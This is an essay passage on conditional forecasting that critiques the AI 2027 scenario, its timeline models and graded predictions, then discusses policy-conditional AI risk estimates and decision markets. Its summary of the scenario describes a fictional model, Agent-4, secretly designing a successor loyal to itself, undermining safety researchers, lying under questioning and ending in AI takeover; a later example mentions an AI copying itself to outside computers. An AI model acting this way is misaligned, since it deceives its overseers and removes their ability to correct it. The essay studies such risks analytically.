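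Climate scientists distinguish predictions, which estimate what will happen given the present state of the air and oceans, from projections, which estimate what would happen if people emitted a given amount of greenhouse gas. Projections are conditional predictions in Popper's sense. The UN's climate panel used four emission pathways in its 2013 report. On the lowest, the average temperature in 2081–2100 would be 0.3 to 1.7 °C above that of 1986–2005, and on the highest, called RCP8.5, it would be 2.6 to 4.8 °C above.

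The researchers who designed the pathways gave them no probabilities, but many scientists and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were a forecast of what would happen without new climate policies. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected that following this pathway would mean burning about five times as much coal by 2100, which they thought increasingly implausible. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, answered that total CO2 emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 per cent of the pathway.

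The dispute over RCP8.5 was about how likely the pathway was, which its designers had never said. Someone who thinks the pathway is far too pessimistic can still accept the conditional claim that so much greenhouse gas would cause so much warming.

### The authors and their models

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario about AI, appeared in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the think tank RAND's forecasting leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had founded a group that advised politicians on AI; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander turned their material into a story. His post *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, presents the scenario as the sequel to one that Kokotajlo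 wrote in 2021.

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the result and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not a recommendation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who urged people to read it, called it a "scenario-type prediction", which doesn't settle whether it is a scenario or a prediction.

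The title *AI 2027* is misleading about what its authors expected. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and every other year less, has 2027 as her most likely year but still sees an 80 per cent chance that it won't happen then. According to Lifland, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

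The dates come from two models. One estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters extended the trend in METR's measurements of the time horizon, at an 80 per cent success rate, to estimate when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. They also allowed for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

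The other model covers the steps from there to superintelligence. For each step, the group estimated how long people would need without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed them up. If people alone would need four years and AI makes research eight times as fast, the step takes six months. In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The group thought progress during that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster, so the year's progress could take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

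### The story and the vote

AI 2027 begins in 2025 with AI assistants that order food and make embarrassing mistakes. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help. China gathers its best researchers around the company DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2.

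In March OpenBrain's new model, Agent-3, does the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. Algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because the company lacks the computing power for more experiments. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Its 300,000 copies make a year of algorithmic progress every week.

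OpenBrain rewarded Agent-4 in training for succeeding at tasks but could not reliably check whether it was honest. Agent-4 now plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims instead of OpenBrain's. The company's safety researchers find signs of this, including evidence that Agent-4 has been undermining some of their work. In October someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Other staff answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

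In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick changes that remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect its own interests. Agent-5 soon advises senior politicians and generals. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the US president turns them down because America is winning. The story ends with human extinction.

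In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. Researchers question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so that people can read its thoughts. The president makes the other American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and does what people tell it. By 2030 there has been a bloodless coup in China, and the United States controls a world government.

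### Which parts depend on a choice

Until October 2027, AI 2027 follows a single course of events. It includes many human decisions, such as China's theft of Agent-2 and the president's refusal to nationalise OpenBrain, but gives only one outcome for each. In Popper's terms this part is unconditional prophecy, and so is most of what follows the vote. In the slowdown ending, for example, the president considers a deal with China but chooses to race for victory. AI 2027 leaves one later question open, which is whether the committee eventually gives up its power, and lists reasons for expecting either answer.

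The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same committee vote but answer different questions. The race ending follows what seemed most plausible after the vote. The slowdown ending follows what seemed most likely to leave people in control, so its outcome was fixed first and the path to it worked out afterwards. Although the vote resembles a shift from prophecy to conditional prediction, *AI 2027* therefore does not claim that people will keep control if the committee slows down and die if it doesn't. The slowdown branch closes with a reminder that the scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easily researchers can give AI the right aims.

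If slowing down raised the chance of people keeping control from 20 per cent to 35, to use invented numbers, that would be an excellent reason to slow down, even though people would still probably lose control. In AI 2027, people lose control in one ending and keep it in the other, so a reader who compares the two learns little about how much the vote matters.

AI 2027 makes a much better conditional prediction in an explanatory box. In the story, Agent-3 reasons in long strings of numbers instead of words, which makes it more capable but hard to understand. The box says that if the first AI systems to automate AI research still reason in honest English, people will notice bad aims much more easily, and the story should be more hopeful. Companies can decide how their models reason, and researchers can check on today's models how often reading the reasoning exposes bad behaviour. The prediction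 doesn't depend on a committee or a date, and it does fairly well on all four tests from the discussion of technological prediction.

### Inevitability

Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, criticised the scenario soon after it came out, and discussed it with Jessica Dai in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Her main complaint was that it presents the future as something that happens to people. She said its authors stressed their skill as forecasters, told one smooth story, and did not point out where readers could change the course of events. A friend of hers who works on AI safety found it depressing. She also thought it bleak that humanity's future in the scenario depends on whether two committee members change sides.

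According to Huang, Kokotajlo told her that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but didn't expect the scenario to have that much influence. He said the group would publish policy recommendations later, and that people would understand them better once they knew where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence behind the scenes. Huang thought that he underrated his influence, and that the group could have waited and published the recommendations together with the scenario.

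Her criticism is fair for the story up to the vote, because until then nobody has a second option. Kokotajlo's reply is reasonable about the order of publication, since a warning often has to come before a remedy. His reply is weaker on influence, because he can't easily hope to start a public conversation and also assume that it will change little. Predicting accurately is also hard to reconcile with warning people. Jonah's forecast was wrong because Nineveh listened, and if governments had responded to the scenario by slowing AI down, it would have been less accurate as a forecast.

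Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read AI 2027, including the US vice president, JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government would pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The majority in the scenario's race ending reasons in much the same way. But American politicians were already worried about China before AI 2027 was written, so Vance's answer is not evidence that the scenario influenced him in either direction.

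The recommendations came in July 2026, 15 months after the first scenario, as *AI 2040*, a plan for a verified agreement between the United States and China. It offered governments a better option than the first scenario had. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as saying that "we're currently on track for this really scary status quo" and that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

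### A curve that reaches infinity

Other criticism concerned the model used to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. A computational physicist who reviewed the code in 2025 objected most strongly to one of the model's curves, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The forecasters gave this curve about 40 per cent of the weight.

They started with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then

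4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, this approaches 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts. Lifland thought a superhuman coder might need a horizon of ten years. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach ten years of full-time work, before accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time |
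|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes delays the forecast by only eight months. The forecast therefore depends very little on what AI can do now and almost entirely on the 10 per cent figure, which the forecasters treated as certain and supported with little evidence.

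AI 2027 gives one good argument for a curve of this type. If an AI ever becomes better than people at every task, its time horizon will be infinite. But this doesn't show that the horizon will become infinite within 45 months, or that each doubling will take 10 per cent less time than the last.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He disagreed with the critic about method, but accepted some of his points and dropped one of his own arguments for the curve. In July 2025 the group moved its median date for the superhuman coder 1.5 years later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December it corrected its graph of time horizons, because the original line did not come from the model it was supposed to illustrate.

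This was good scientific behaviour, and Popper would have approved of it. But the group did not change the story, which still has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. Readers have to open an expandable box to learn that the group has changed its mind.

### Grading the forecast

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates how fast each quantity moved relative to the scenario, with 100 per cent meaning exactly on pace. Overall, progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

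The results varied by subject. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. On a test of fixing software bugs, where the best score had been 72 per cent, AI 2027 predicted 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, and the best model reached 74.5. The speed-up from using AI in research was also well behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start. Time horizons were growing at 66 per cent of the pace on the faulty graph but 104 per cent of the pace in the model itself, so their growth was either well behind the forecast or slightly ahead of it, depending on whether the graph or the model counts as the forecast.

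The total also depends on how they averaged. Averaging within subjects first gave results between 58 and 66 per cent. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less informative than AI's abilities.

The choice of pace changes the dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027. If progress from April 2025 runs at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff lasts from late 2027 to mid-2029, which matches the group's own figures. At 84 per cent, it would last from about May 2027 to July 2028. The group also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly than before, which gave its final estimate of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

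Later evidence has been closer to the story. A commenter on Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, writes that revenue has moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading. In August 2026 Kokotajlo worked out dates for paces of 60 and 75 per cent. The story gives the leading company annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's revenue was near $70 billion a year. Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

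Dai had expected forecasters to respond to a missed prediction by saying that the general trend was still consistent with the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo did better, because they published the misses with numbers and moved their dates. But their method still allows a version of the response she feared. They check whether events are "roughly on track" and, if so, adjust only the speed, but they don't say what would count as being off track. Bukharin claimed to know the direction of history but not its velocity, and a forecaster who can always change the velocity risks ending up in the same position.

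The graders found one error of direction, in the size of OpenBrain's lead. The story has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore puts two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. It also changes what happens after the company discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned. A closer race gives each company less time to stop and investigate, so the size of the lead may well matter more to the outcome than the year in which these events happen.

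### With and without a probability

On the AXRP podcast, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. Popper preferred bold scientific theories for much the same reason, but a single contrary observation refutes a theory. A scenario writer knows when publishing that many details will be wrong, so a wrong detail teaches readers little unless the writer has said which details matter.

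A scenario without a probability is hard to refute. If China never steals a model from an American company, *AI 2027* can still be defended as a description of one possible future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, is more cautious still. Its range for AI progress up to 2030 includes a slowdown or plateau, growth at the present rate, and a dramatic acceleration if AI begins to speed up AI research, and it assigns no probabilities to them. This range is useful to a government that wants a policy that would work in all three cases, but it covers so much that hardly anything could show it to be wrong.

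Readers will also assign their own probabilities to scenarios, as they did with RCP8.5. The climatologist Stephen Schneider warned of this in *Nature* in 2001, complaining that the UN climate panel had published emission scenarios without saying how likely each was. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that scientists get probabilities from repeated experiments and observed frequencies, and that nobody has these for the future of society. Forecasters can't measure such a probability, but if they refuse to estimate it, less informed people will.

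Adding a probability brings back the other problem, because "There is a 2 per cent chance that events will go like this" is still an unconditional forecast, even though it doesn't claim certainty. The probability also has to be small. If a story has ten turning points, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11 per cent. With 20 turning points, the chance is about 1 per cent.

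Adding detail to a story like *AI 2027* tends to make it easier for readers to believe, even though it makes the story less likely to be true. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the second group gave them a probability about three times as high, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

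A branching scenario can avoid both problems if its writer attaches probabilities to what follows from each choice rather than to the story as a whole. She might say that companies have a 70 per cent chance of catching a dangerously misaligned model if their models reason in readable English, and a 30 per cent chance if they don't, without needing to know which they will choose. Researchers could test a weaker version of her claim many times by training bad aims into small models and counting how often other researchers find them. The story then only helps readers imagine the choice, so its unlikely details do no harm.

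This works only if the branches start from decisions that real people face, and if the writer asks in every branch what would most probably happen next. Ten successive choices between two options would give 1,024 endings, so she also has to choose the few decisions that matter most and average over the rest.

The AI Futures Project has now written two scenarios that can roughly be compared as branches of government policy. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow down before superintelligence arrives, whereas in *AI 2027* they do not, and even in the slowdown ending a treaty comes only afterwards. The comparison is not a fair one, because the group wrote *AI 2027* to show what it thought might happen and *AI 2040* to show what it would recommend. A president who wants to compare them also needs to know how an agreement would most probably fail, and how much safer the world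 would be if it lasted only a few years.

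## Estimates of AI risk that depend on policy

A president deciding whether to sign such an agreement would want to know the probability of a catastrophe if she signs and the probability if she refuses. Forecasters have begun to publish estimates like these, and the best documented are about epidemics.

### Epidemics with and without safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

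The researchers then described 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked for a new estimate for each. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI could do that. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports similar results for the superforecasters.

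Experts also estimated how policy would affect the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Next, they also assumed that AI companies kept the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of their best models private and stopped users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and that the major economies required firms selling made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders. The median estimate fell to 0.4 per cent.

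On these figures, the safeguards would remove nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. A reduction of 0.85 percentage points, multiplied by at least 100,000 deaths, would save at least 850 lives a year on average. A government could compare that with the cost of screening DNA orders.

The figures are not reliable to the nearest quarter of a percentage point, though. The median risk estimate seems to have been slightly higher for a high score on a virology test than for half the world's amateurs being able to make live influenza virus. This is odd, even though the two medians may come from different experts.

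The experts also misjudged when the condition would be met. Most participants thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Even though the condition holds, we may not be able to conclude, as Popper's physician does about scarlet fever, that the predicted outcome follows and the risk for 2028 is 1.5 per cent. The experts were imagining a capability arriving about five years earlier than they expected, which meant imagining unusually fast progress in AI generally, and part of the 1.5 per cent may reflect that. A test score also doesn't cause epidemics. If a company trained its model to fail the test but left it just as helpful to someone making a virus, the risk would not go back down to 0.3 per cent. The 1.5 per cent is the risk to expect on learning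 the score, not the effect of changing it.

### Treaties, races and the pace of AI

Estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI are much rougher. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the five plans that *AI 2040* considers. Plan A is the agreement with China. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages rival projects to gain time. Under Plan C, the leading company uses up its lead on safety work. Under Plan D, the companies race. Under Plan S, governments shut down AI development.

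Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. The plan's authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. The only estimate for Plan C is in words. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says the plan assumes that a responsible company leads its rivals by one to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several of those months, but still calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome".

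These estimates rank the plans by risk, but the difference between two estimates does not measure how much risk a government would avoid by choosing one plan over another. Some estimates are for "total catastrophe" and others are for "loss of control," which are different outcomes. The estimate for Plan C also assumes a responsible leader, which no government can create by choosing Plan C.

It is also unclear what counts as adopting Plan A. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the plan would still provide much of its benefit if governments only partly carried it out. Nate Soares doubts that it would work as written, because he expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He likes it mainly because trying it might produce evidence that persuades governments to switch to Plan S.

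The president would be choosing whether to sign, and an agreement can collapse after she signs it. Suppose that 15 per cent is the risk if the agreement lasts, that the risk is 55 per cent if it collapses, and that it has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing. The risk after signing is then

(0.6 × 15) + (0.4 × 55) = 9 + 22 = 31 per cent.

So the 15 per cent could be right and still be less than half the figure she needs.

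The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a larger panel's median forecasts of AI catastrophe, conditional on the pace of AI progress rather than on policy. In May and June 2026 the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. It asked them to assume either slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

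| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Nobody told the experts why progress was slow, so the last row is not evidence that a government could cut the risk from 10 per cent to 2 by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology is harder than people think, in which case AI would be weak everywhere. If governments enforced the slowdown instead, one country might cheat, or companies might know how to build something dangerous and be waiting for permission.

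The experts also had to guess what governments would do. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill so many people. The median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The 10 per cent estimate therefore averages over futures with and without such restrictions.

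Restrictions are also difficult to define. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as a restriction because the models had already been released.

Outside AI, researchers have asked about policy more directly. In a study of nuclear risk published by Open Nuclear Network (2024), 110 experts and 41 superforecasters answered questions about how a nuclear catastrophe might come about. A month later, nearly all of them answered a second survey about policies that might prevent one. No AI panel of that size seems to have published separate risk estimates for different policies, although the biological study gave them for a few safeguards.

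### Learning of a pause and ordering one

"The risk if the policy is adopted" can mean either the probability that a forecaster should give on learning that a government has adopted the policy, or the probability that would result if somebody made the government adopt it. The two can differ widely.

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that we live in a world where AI is dangerous, and a 0.8 probability that we live in one where it is fairly safe. Governments get some warning, so they pause AI development with probability 0.8 in a dangerous world and 0.1 in a safe one. Without a pause, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.4 in a dangerous world and 0.01 in a safe one. A pause halves both probabilities. Out of 10,000 worlds with these probabilities, we should expect the following.

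| Kind of world | Number | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, governments pause | 1,600 | 320 |
| Safe, governments pause | 800 | 4 |
| Dangerous, no pause | 400 | 160 |
| Safe, no pause | 7,200 | 72 |

In this example, a pause always halves the risk of catastrophe. Governments pause in 2,400 worlds, and 324 of these (13.5 per cent) have a catastrophe. They don't pause in 7,600 worlds, and 232 of these (3.1 per cent) have one. The rate is more than four times as high with a pause because governments mostly pause when the risk is already high, so comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that pausing increases the risk.

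Suppose someone could make every government pause. There would be catastrophes in 400 of the 2,000 dangerous worlds and 40 of the 8,000 safe ones, or 4.4 per cent overall. If no government paused, there would be 800 and 80, or 8.8 per cent.

A forecaster who gives the minister 13.5 and 3.1 has correctly said what to expect on hearing that governments have paused, or that they haven't. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, she has reported P(catastrophe | pause), but the minister needs P(catastrophe | do(pause)). The forecaster weights dangerous worlds by their share of the worlds that pause, which is two-thirds. The minister should weight them by their share of all worlds, which is one-fifth, because signing an order doesn't make the world more dangerous.

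Popper's technological predictions have to be of the minister's kind, because his engineer wants to know how buttresses affect a shelter. A survey of the coast might find that shelters with buttresses collapse more often than those without, because people add buttresses where the typhoons are worst. An engineer would be badly wrong to leave them off because of this finding.

The error can also go in the other direction. Perhaps the United States and China would sign Plan A only in futures where both have unusually competent governments that trust each other a little. Those futures would be safer than average even without the agreement, so Kokotajlo's 15 per cent would be too low for a president who signs in a less promising world. But if governments sign only after a frightening disaster, the estimate would be too high. A reader would need to know what sort of world Kokotajlo was imagining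 to tell whether his estimate is too low or too high.

One solution is to estimate the risk separately for each kind of world. In the example, the risk in a dangerous world is 20 per cent with a pause and 40 per cent without, and in a safe world it is 0.5 per cent with a pause and 1 per cent without. Both comparisons correctly show that a pause halves the risk. This works if the forecaster has included everything that affects both the government's decision and the danger. Real governments respond to many things, such as public fear, incidents and advice from companies, and most of these are also evidence about the danger.

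Another way is to ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy for reasons unrelated to the danger. The experts in the biological study were probably answering a question close to this one, because the researchers fixed the AI capability first and then added the safeguards. But an expert could still have thought that countries that screen DNA orders are more careful in other ways.

The economist Jason Abaluck accepts that forecasts of a policy's effects matter more for decisions than ordinary conditional forecasts do. He still prefers to start with ordinary conditional forecasts, because a policy's effects depend on its details. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck 2026) proposes that AI systems with access to every leading company's code and training runs estimate the probability of disasters if a company carries on as planned. A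 high estimate would trigger oversight, and probably a pause. It would show that some action is needed, but not which action.

His conditions are unusually precise. In one example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without extra biological safeguards, and the outcome is an incident anywhere in the world that kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Judges could settle most of this, although they might disagree about the cause.

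Precision doesn't remove the problem in the example of the pause. Suppose GPT-7 has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model leads to disaster 40 per cent of the time. Releasing it without further checks would carry an 8 per cent risk of disaster. If officials do their own checks and stop nine out of ten dangerous models, a released model has only about a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the risk given release is about 1 per cent. An evaluator that assumed these checks and correctly reported 1 per cent might not trigger the pause. Abaluck's evaluators would have to estimate the risk of releasing GPT-7 without those checks.

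### Betting on policies

The same confusion has affected a proposal to use betting markets to guide government decisions. In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on an outcome given some decision. A contract might cost 12 cents and pay a dollar if there is a catastrophe after a pause. If there is no pause, traders get their money back. In principle, a government can run one market for pausing and one for not pausing, and choose the option whose contract has the lower price.

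The economist Robin Hanson described decision markets in 1999 and later called governing by them "futarchy". Under futarchy, voters would choose the goals and traders would predict which policies achieve them. This is close to Popper's division of labour between citizens and scientists, with traders in place of scientists.

Critics object that prices in conditional markets reflect what traders would learn from a decision, as well as its effects. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which a society governed by such markets chooses wrongly. The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares conditional markets to observational studies, in which researchers only watch what people choose to do. In a later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight claims that if there is a 90 per cent chance of A when you observe B, you can infer nothing about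 the chance of A when you do B. This is too strong, since the two chances often agree, but nobody can tell from the price whether they do.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses a real market that Bolton Bailey based on one of dynomight's thought experiments. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. A day before the market closes, everyone learns which type coin B is. The coin with the higher price at the close is flipped. Its contracts pay a dollar if it lands heads, and traders in the other market get their money back.

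Before the announcement, A was the better coin, but traders rightly bid B's price far above A's. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, nobody would flip it, and the traders would get their money back. If it turned out to be the heads coin, they would win. Someone who read the early prices as the chance of heads would have chosen the wrong coin, though the prices were accurate by the close.

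In a second version, which is purely hypothetical, the market may close before the announcement. Each day there is one chance in 30 that the market closes at once and one chance in 30 that everyone learns what kind of coin B is. Suppose traders expect B to be flipped unless they learn that it is the tails coin. Out of 100 cases, the market closes first in 50. B is flipped in all of these and lands heads in 29.5. In the other 50, B is flipped only in the 29.5 cases where it is the heads coin. Bets on B therefore stand in 79.5 cases and pay in 59 of them, so a contract is worth about 74 cents, even though B has only a 59 per cent chance of heads.

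Choosing B over A lowers the chance of heads by just one percentage point here, but the loss could be larger. If B had only a 45 per cent chance of being the heads coin, the same calculation would give a price of 62 cents. That is still above A's 60 cents, so the market would select B even though it is 15 percentage points less likely to land heads.

Hanson accepts both cases and thinks the flaw is minor. The bias arises only when the decision-maker uses information that came out after traders set the price. He has suggested allowing trades by people with inside knowledge of the decision, and announcing the time of a decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

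These remedies might work for a company choosing a supplier, but they suit a treaty on AI less well. Information about AI arrives throughout the months of negotiation, so traders pricing the option to wait have to predict all the later decisions. Hanson's approach would still be better than a single market opened years in advance.

Hanson also mentions making some decisions at random, which solves the problem completely. If a lottery decides whether governments pause, the danger can't influence the decision. Among the invented worlds, 4.4 per cent of those that paused by lottery would have a catastrophe, compared with 8.8 per cent of those that didn't pause. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for the same reason.

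According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a random decision rule can also reward traders for truthful forecasts while still choosing the option with the best forecast most of the time. A rule that always picks that option doesn't always reward truthful forecasts, so traders may manipulate the result. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) mentions a proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win.

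*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the lottery sometimes requires people to take the option with the worse forecast. Suppose a government in the invented example would pause, but a lottery cancels the pause one time in 20. This adds 0.05 × 4.4, or about 0.2 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe. A minister would struggle to defend that to voters, and a single draw in one country would produce no record to learn from.

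*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues more broadly that the accuracy of ordinary prediction markets doesn't carry over to markets that make decisions. It says an ordinary market has no effect on the event, whereas a decision market determines it. Popper would have doubted that ordinary markets have no effect, since a high price for a bank's failure could start a run on the bank. But the conclusion is sound, because a good record on elections is not evidence that a government could use a market to predict what a treaty would do.

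### Scoring forecasts for policies that nobody adopts

Suppose a forecaster avoids all these confusions and publishes estimates of 4.4 if governments pause and 8.8 if they don't. If governments do pause, nobody will find out what would have happened without a pause, so the 8.8 can't be checked.

The 4.4 per cent estimate is not much easier to test. The probability of seeing no catastrophe after a pause is 95.6 per cent if the risk is 4.4 per cent and 91.2 per cent if it is 8.8, so that outcome would barely help us choose between them. By an ordinary statistical calculation, researchers would need to see roughly 500 worlds with a pause and 500 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The biological study faces the same difficulty. A 2028 without an epidemic would hardly favour an estimate of 0.3 per cent over one of 1.5, because both make that outcome almost certain. An epidemic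 would be real evidence for the higher estimate, which makes it five times as likely, but nobody wants to test the estimates by waiting for one.

Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on a question that will probably never be settled. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this problem in a project where people bet on whether published research findings would hold up if other scientists repeated the studies. Scientists were going to repeat only a few, so bettors might guess which ones and neglect the rest. The organisers therefore picked studies at random and multiplied the winnings. If a study has a 5 per cent chance of selection, each correct bet on it pays 20 times as much, so bettors expect to gain as much as if scientists were certain to repeat it. This works only if every study has some chance of selection and the organisers know what it is. Nobody can calculate the chance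 of a treaty with China in that way, and that chance depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

Some researchers propose paying forecasters for agreeing with other well-informed forecasters, because their forecasts can't be checked against outcomes. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that markets that settle this way reward honesty only if the traders share a common prior, meaning that they would all believe the same thing if they had the same evidence. People who forecast AI catastrophes don't seem to share one. The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Zvi quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people, like him, who don't.

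Popper would have had the more basic objection that agreement among experts does not test their forecasts. The young Viennese Marxists of 1919 would have predicted one another's forecasts very accurately, but that would not have shown that the forecasts were correct.

### Tests that people can actually run

It is better to break a long-range forecast into parts and check the ones that come due soon. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, in which each question is about an event that would shift people's estimates of later ones. It looked for short-run questions whose answers would most change a forecast of human extinction from AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers by 2028, and puts the risk of extinction at 8 per cent if it does and 2 per cent if it doesn't.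 Her overall figure is 3.8 per cent. By 2029 people will know whether the copying happened, which gives some evidence about her 30 per cent estimate and determines which of the other two figures applies.

But the 8 and the 2 are still untested. Watching for the event shows which condition holds, but not whether her estimate for that condition was right. The same is true of a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated, given various hypothetical results, how much AI progress would speed up and how that would affect society. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* recommends scoring forecasters on observable stand-ins for the outcome, which also makes the lottery unnecessary. Somebody still has to know, however, that the stand-in is a good guide to the outcome.

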